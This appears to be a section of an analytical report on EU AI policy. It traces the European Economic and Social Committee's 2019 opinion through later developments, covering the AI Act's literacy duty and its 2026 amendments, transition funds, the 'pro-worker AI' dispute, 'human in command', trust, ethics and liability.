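The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty when it took effect on 27 July 2026. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The regulation also requires the Commission and the member states to help firms comply, and the Commission to publish practical examples.

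A firm could probably meet the new duty with a course that teaches its staff little. The old wording was also hard to enforce, since it did not define a "sufficient" level. But it at least referred to a result, so a worker or an inspector could have argued that a firm had fallen short.

The duty also covers fewer people than the Committee wanted. The legal definition of AI literacy in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* includes the knowledge that "affected persons" need to understand AI's opportunities, risks and possible harm. Yet Article 4 covers only staff and others who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf, so it doesn't directly help a job applicant whom an AI system rejects. The Committee wanted society at large to understand AI, and for most people that still depends on schools and public information.

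### From an adjustment fund to a transition fund

Training will not save every job, so in paragraph 4.8 the EESC asks the member states to plan for the regions and sectors that AI affects most, and to protect people who are "unemployable". The Commission wanted to strengthen the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, and the Committee welcomes this as progress towards a full "transition fund" that would help people through the move to digital technology.

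The Globalisation Adjustment Fund helps workers after large redundancies. Member states apply for money to pay for retraining, job-search support or help with starting a business. In 2019 a case normally needed at least 500 redundancies, and the government had to link them to changes in world trade or a global economic crisis. Automation alone did not qualify. In 2018 the Commission had proposed lowering the threshold and accepting other causes, including automation.

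The Committee does not describe the replacement fund it wants. The word "transition" suggests support that begins before people lose their jobs and covers whole regions or sectors, while the existing fund responds to a single event. This difference matters because AI's effects on jobs may be gradual. If a thousand firms each choose not to replace two retiring clerks, 2,000 jobs disappear without any redundancies, so an adjustment fund has nobody to help.

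The Committee gives no budget for a transition fund and does not say who would qualify, or how a government would show that AI was the cause when a firm cuts jobs for several reasons. It also does not explain what the new fund would add to the European Social Fund, which already paid for training.

The EU adopted the stronger version of the existing fund in April 2021, as Regulation 2021/691. The regulation lowered the threshold to 200 redundancies and covers any major restructuring, whatever its cause. This met the Committee's immediate wish, but in 2024 the EU cut the fund's annual spending ceiling from EUR 186 million (in 2018 prices) to EUR 30 million. In 2021 the EU also set up a Just Transition Fund of EUR 17.5 billion for regions that depend on coal and other carbon-intensive industries. That fund resembles what the Committee had in mind, but it serves the climate transition, and the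 EU has not created a digital counterpart.

It is unlikely to do so in the next budget. The Globalisation Adjustment Fund's current rules run until the end of 2027. For 2028 to 2034, the Commission has proposed a single plan for each member state, which would combine programmes the EU now runs separately, including social ones, according to the European Parliament's *National and regional partnership plans, European territorial cooperation and EU facility 2028-2034*. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, warns that merging the European Social Fund+ and the Just Transition Fund into these plans could weaken their social and regional goals. Governments could still use their plans to help workers whom AI displaces, but that help would compete with farming and regional development for the same money. The budget negotiations were due to end in late 2026.

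### The dispute over "pro-worker AI"

The Committee had been almost unanimous in 2019, but in January 2025 only 142 of 259 members (55%) supported its opinion on "pro-worker AI". The Workers' Group had proposed the opinion under a title that referred to the unions' role in preventing AI's negative effects on work. The Committee later merged the proposal with a request from the Polish presidency of the Council. The EESC reported after the vote that the opinion's rapporteur, Franca Salis-Madinier, called for more training for women, older people, less-skilled workers and people with disabilities, who have fewer chances to work with AI.

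The two sides agreed on more than the vote suggests. The EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025), which records the debate, contains the employers' full counter-opinion. In it, they endorse training, "human in command" and social dialogue (talks between employers and workers' representatives), all of which were already in the 2019 opinion. The two sides disagreed about whether workers needed new legal rights to make social dialogue effective.

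*Pro-worker AI*, an opinion backed by a majority of the EESC, calls for an EU legal instrument to close gaps in workers' protection. The EU already has rules on how platforms such as delivery apps use software to assign, monitor or evaluate work, known as algorithmic management. The Committee wants to extend these rules to all workers. It also wants stronger rules on consulting staff before an employer introduces high-risk AI, and it wants workers' representatives to see the employer's assessment of the data protection risks.

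The employers replied that there were no gaps. They counted 116 pieces of EU digital legislation and argued that changing the rules before they had taken full effect would discourage investment. They also objected to treating every company as if it were a digital platform.

The employers' point about timing is reasonable, but the number of laws is weak evidence, since most of the 116 are not about employment. Article 22 of the GDPR allows fully automated decisions in some cases, for instance with a person's explicit consent, so the employers overstate it when they write that it prohibits such decisions in employment. Their strong objection to extending the platform rules also suggests that existing law does not already give all workers the protections that platform workers have, because if it did, the extension would change little for most companies.

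The employers' case weakened further when the EU loosened the AI Act's literacy duty in 2026 and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The employers had cited both as existing safeguards. The majority had called for the literacy duty to be implemented swiftly.

Each side also accused the other of ignoring the facts. Mira-Maria Danisman, one of the employers, said there was too little data on AI in European workplaces to justify more regulation. The Committee had asked for better statistics on this in 2019 (paragraph 4.1). The employers did cite an OECD survey in which about 80% of workers who used AI in finance and manufacturing said it had improved their performance, while 8% said it had made it worse. The survey is useful evidence about people who work with AI, but it leaves out those who lost their jobs because of it. Sophia Reisecker, who spoke against the counter-opinion,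 argued that a lack of investment, not regulation, was holding back innovation.

National governments have since had the same disagreement. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission vice-president responsible for jobs, promised legislation on "quality jobs" by the end of 2026. Agence Europe reported that Austria welcomed the prospect of a European framework, while Belgium, Sweden and Estonia opposed any new initiative that lacked a solid justification.

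## Trust, ethics and legal rules

The employers and workers who clashed over AI in 2025 agreed on at least one principle, "human in command". In the counter-opinion that the EESC (2025) published, the employers used it to support their case, arguing that EU law on AI already follows it. Both sides could endorse the phrase partly because its meaning is so open. The Committee's 2019 opinion relies on it but does not define it.

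### What "human in command" means

The definition comes from an earlier EESC opinion on AI and society, titled *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017) in its Polish edition. The Committee wrote the opinion on its own initiative and adopted it on 31 May 2017 by 159 votes to three, with 14 abstentions. The rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the Workers' Group. In paragraph 1.6, the Committee recommends an approach in which the development of AI is responsible, safe and useful. An EESC position paper (2019) gives the rest of the definition in English: "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times".

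In an EESC press release, Muller argued that "human in command" means people should keep technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how" it enters their daily lives, including which tasks they hand over to it. This is broader than having a person check individual outputs, an arrangement often called "human in the loop". For example, a radiologist might approve or correct each of a system's readings. Human in command also requires that people can decide not to use the system for children's scans, or to stop using it altogether.

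According to Agence Europe's *EESC says EU has something to say on artificial intelligence*, Muller wanted the degree of risk to determine who decides, so the principle does not require a person to check everything. People would take high-risk decisions, possibly with a machine's help. A machine could take other decisions, as long as a person could explain its "reasons". The Committee had acknowledged in 2017 that explaining them is difficult, because neural networks are often black boxes even to their developers (paragraph 3.11).

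The people in command of an AI system may not be the workers it affects. For example, a manager may decide if, when and how software monitors a warehouse, while the staff have no say. In 2017, the Committee wanted workers to help develop the systems they work with and to keep enough autonomy and control (paragraph 3.25). In 2019, it asked organisations only to inform and consult their employees.

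The phrase occurs twice in the 2019 opinion. In paragraph 1.1 it is a principle the EU must follow to succeed in global competition, and in paragraph 5.2 it is an issue that well-informed people will be able to consider. Neither paragraph gives anyone a specific duty. The footnotes are little help in finding the definition. The footnote on earlier AI opinions cites page 43 of the Official Journal issue containing the 2017 opinion, but the opinion begins on page 1.

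### From knowledge to a competitive edge

The Committee's argument on trust has three premises: knowledge reduces concern about AI, people need to trust AI before they will adopt it, and trustworthiness can give Europe a competitive edge.

In paragraph 5.2, the EESC says that concerns "will presumably decrease" as people learn what AI is, how they can use it and how it reaches decisions. This is likely if their concerns are based on mistakes, but learning more can also give people good reason to worry. For example, a customer who thought a bank's fraud detector never made mistakes would rightly start to worry on learning that it wrongly flags one honest customer in ten.

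ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that Muller co-founded, makes a similar point about buyers in its *Apply AI Strategy Submission of Evidence* (2025). It criticises the assumption that AI is ready for full-scale deployment and asks for a critical assessment of AI's limitations. Some organisations that make such an assessment will decide not to use AI. The Committee allows for this in paragraph 4.1, where it wants trust "based on critical thinking". Critical thinking should increase trust only in systems that deserve it, so education cannot make up for poor products.

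The OECD survey that the employers cited in 2025 weakly supports the first premise, because its figures are about performance rather than trust, and people who already liked AI may have been quicker to use it.

The second premise, in paragraph 5.1, is that Europe needs "solid trust" in AI to seize its opportunities. Yet people often use technology they do not trust, because it is convenient or because someone else has chosen it for them. The EESC's own opinion *Human-centric artificial intelligence*, adopted in October 2019, cites studies of social networks, games and video services that use AI to keep people online for as long as possible. Heavy use of such a service is weak evidence that its users trust it.

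ChatGPT is another difficult case for the Committee's premise. In a debate reported in the EESC's *Apply AI Strategy*, Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, while Europe's best models had users "in the low millions". These figures do not measure trust, but many users may well trust ChatGPT. If they do, an American company has won trust on a scale that European developers have not. The premise is more convincing for hospitals, banks and public authorities, which have to justify their choice of system to patients, customers or courts.

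Reddel nevertheless called trustworthy AI Europe's competitive advantage, which is the Committee's third premise. He compared it with the reliability of Airbus aircraft and of the chip-making machines built by the Dutch company ASML. But both companies' products are also highly capable, and a reliable machine that did much less than its rivals would not sell as well. The Committee acknowledged this in paragraph 2.7 with its proviso about the other components of competitiveness. Reddel's own user figures suggest that those components were not in place in January 2026.

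Buyers also need some way to recognise a trustworthy system. A careful developer spends more on testing, but buyers have no reason to pay extra if its product looks the same as a careless rival's. In 2017 the Committee proposed a European certificate and label for responsible AI, and in October 2019 it proposed a "trusted-AI Business Certificate" for companies that follow the rules. It included neither idea in its opinion on the plan, although the claim about a competitive edge depends on a scheme like these.

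The Committee also links trust to social benefit, saying in paragraph 5.5 that AI can count as "doing good" if it brings prosperity, health and environmental gains. But people whom a system treats badly will take little comfort from a benefit to society as a whole. As other ways to build trust, the Committee recommends in paragraph 5.6 involving civil society in policy, tailoring public services to citizens and considering blockchain, a technology for keeping shared records that are hard to alter. A blockchain can help show that nobody has changed the record of a decision, but not that the decision was fair.

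### Ethics as part of sustainable development

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, shortly before the Committee's vote. The Committee merely "takes note" of them in paragraph 5.3. It stresses reliable data, transparent decisions and inclusiveness, and calls for discussion of profiling and of what people need in order to challenge an AI decision.

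The Committee then uses its own framework, sustainable development, and places most of the ethical debate in the social dimension (paragraph 5.4). The environmental dimension covers energy, raw materials and products that become obsolete too early. Under the economic dimension, AI must be "productive, profitable and competitive".

The expert group instead set seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

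- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The Committee's framework makes the environment one of three dimensions, whereas the guidelines include it as half of one requirement and do not require profitability. The Committee's approach has the advantage of covering effects that a narrow debate about fairness would miss, such as the electricity a system consumes. It is also closer to how a company or a ministry decides, since neither will keep using a system that loses money.

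The risk is that organisations could weigh profit against rights. If a cheap system discriminates slightly more than an expensive one, an organisation could claim that its economic gain makes up for the social harm. The Committee would presumably reject this, because it demands full compliance with the law, but it offers no rule for conflicts that remain once the law is met. The seven requirements can also conflict with one another, but they do not include profit.

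The Committee soon dropped its framework, and in October 2019 it organised its detailed comments around the seven requirements instead. It also criticised the Commission for proposing no specific way to link the climate and digital transitions.

### Ethics as ordinary management

In paragraph 5.8, the Committee argues that AI ethics is not "separate or different from ethics in general". It wants organisations to build AI ethics into their strategies, codes of conduct and regular management, including staff consultation, monitoring and audits. It calls this "most important", ahead of the legal review it requests in the previous paragraph.

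There is a good case for this, because the managers who control budgets and purchases can stop a project, while a separate ethics team may have no power to do so. Staff who use a system every day may also notice faults that its developer missed.

Ordinary management may lack the expertise to assess AI systems. An auditor who is used to checking expenses may not know how to test whether a model works less well for older women. Consulting employees also leaves the final decision with the employer and excludes customers and job applicants. The Committee attaches no penalty to any of these recommendations, so the managers most likely to adopt them are probably those who already take ethics seriously.

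### Existing law before new law

The Committee wants full compliance with existing consumer, labour and company law, and it wants the European Commission to finish its review of safety and liability rules (paragraph 5.7). In the plan, the Commission said it had already asked an expert group to help it write guidance on the Product Liability Directive and develop principles for possible changes to EU and national law.

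The Committee wants test sites and regulatory sandboxes for new products; sandboxes are supervised settings where developers can try out ideas (paragraph 3.8). It also wants member states to recognise each other's test results, so that firms do not have to repeat tests in several countries. It rejects "one-size-fits-all solutions" and recommends policies designed for each sector, with full use of technical standards (paragraph 3.14).

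The Committee does not ask for a dedicated AI law, but it does not rule one out either, since its review could have found gaps that only new legislation would fill. In an October 2019 opinion, it went further and asked policymakers to identify which problems they could leave to codes of ethics and which needed legislation, with oversight and penalties. It also gave priority to clear rules on who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. Members adopted that opinion by 198 votes to one, with four abstentions.

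The AI Act of 2024, a single law for many sectors with detailed duties for "high-risk" systems, is in some ways the opposite of what the Committee wanted in May 2019. Later changes to the Act give some support to the Committee's preference for sectoral rules. In 2026 the EU exempted machinery from the Act's direct application, so that the Commission can add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead. It also created a way to limit the Act's requirements where other product laws offer equivalent protection.

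The EU's experience with compliance also counts against the Committee's dislike of "overly detailed rules". The European Union explains in the amending regulation that compliance proved harder than expected because technical standards and national assessment bodies were late. Standards are necessarily detailed, and they set out what a firm must do to comply. A small company without lawyers may find a long checklist easier to follow than a general duty with no standard.

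### Illustration: ranking job applicants

For example, a retailer that receives 400 applications for ten jobs might buy an AI system to rank the applicants by their CVs, and have a recruiter read only the top 40. The recruiter could remove weak candidates from this shortlist, but would never see a strong candidate among the other 360. To be in command, the retailer would have to decide whether ranking suits these jobs, which criteria are acceptable and when to stop using the system.

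| Question | The 2019 opinion | The AI Act's high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| May the retailer use the system? | Yes, if it complies with existing law | Yes, under specific conditions |
| Do staff have a say? | The retailer should inform and consult them | Employers must inform workers who will be subject to a system, but need not consult them |
| Will applicants know about it? | AI decisions should be transparent, but the Committee sets no duty to tell applicants | The retailer must tell them |
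| Can a rejected applicant object? | The Committee asks for a discussion of the conditions for challenging AI decisions | The applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affects them |
| Who looks for bias? | The retailer, through monitoring and audits of unspecified depth | The developer must meet data quality criteria, and a competent person at the retailer must oversee the system |
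| Who compensates a victim? | The Commission should review liability law | The Act does not say |

The EESC had asked for transparency in AI recruitment systems in an earlier opinion on jobs, and again in its January 2019 position paper. By October 2019 it also wanted employers to consult workers about such systems, and people to remain free to decide differently from the AI. The May 2019 opinion on the Coordinated Plan included none of these points, so an employer using such a system would have to work out what "transparency" meant for its applicants. The EESC later asked for a right to challenge decisions made solely by an algorithm.

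To audit the ranking for bias against an ethnic minority, the retailer needs to know the ethnicity of at least some applicants, but data protection law restricts the use of such data. The 2026 amendments allow companies that use AI systems, as well as those that develop them, to process sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. This makes the audits that the Committee recommended easier to carry out.

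### Sandboxes, high-risk rules and liability in late 2026

The retailer does not yet have to follow the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Euronews reported that these rules cover the analysis of CVs when the Commission proposed to delay them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for AI in employment, according to Mondaq, a legal news service, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Until December 2027, the retailer has to comply with existing data protection, equality and labour law, and with the weakened AI literacy duty. This is close to what the Committee requested in 2019.

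Sandboxes have been delayed too. The Council of the EU announced in June 2026 that national authorities would have until 2 August 2027 to set them up, more than eight years after the Committee's vote. Every member state must have at least one, alone or jointly with others. The Commission's AI Office may open another at EU level, which would give priority to smaller companies. The Commission must also adopt common rules for the sandboxes to avoid fragmentation, in line with the Committee's wish for tests to be recognised across borders.

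The EU has made less progress on liability. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and to show that an AI system caused their harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The EU did revise the Product Liability Directive to cover software, and the new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the loss of a job opportunity. A rejected job applicant would have to rely on national law and the EU's equality directives. Under those directives, if the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer may have to prove that it did not discriminate.

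### Trust as Europe's advantage again

The Committee returned to these questions on 21 January 2026 in *Apply AI Strategy* (2026), its opinion on the Commission's strategy for spreading the use of AI. Members adopted the opinion by 212 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Rudolf Kolbe was the rapporteur and Miroslav Hajnoš was the co-rapporteur.

In the headline of its account of the debate, the Committee claimed that trustworthy AI "can be Europe's competitive advantage". The opinion calls for trustworthy AI and a competitive European industry, but it does not contain this claim.

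The phrase "human in command" does not appear in the 2026 opinion either. The Committee writes of "human-centric" AI and supports the Commission's "AI first" policy, which encourages companies and public bodies to consider AI solutions first when making strategic decisions. The policy is compatible with Muller's principle because organisations can consider AI without adopting it. But an official who starts by looking for a use for AI may spend less time considering whether to use it at all.

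In other respects the Committee was more specific than in 2019. It proposed quality seals and ethical frameworks for individual sectors, which could help buyers recognise a trustworthy system. It also supported independent ethics boards for sectors and regions, whereas it had previously relied on each organisation's own management. It wanted effective redress and compensation for people affected by automated decisions in public services.

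The Committee's position on liability is less clear. It urges the Commission to close gaps and repeats its call for a "comprehensive" liability framework, but also warns against "fragmented new obligations". A legislator could cite the opinion to support either a new directive or waiting for more evidence.

The Committee also called for an EU framework on algorithmic management. Nobody voted against the text, although the "pro-worker AI" opinion had divided members a year earlier. The Committee asked for transparency, accountability and redress for workers, but it also promised to preserve "company-level flexibility" and did not specify whether the framework should be a binding law.
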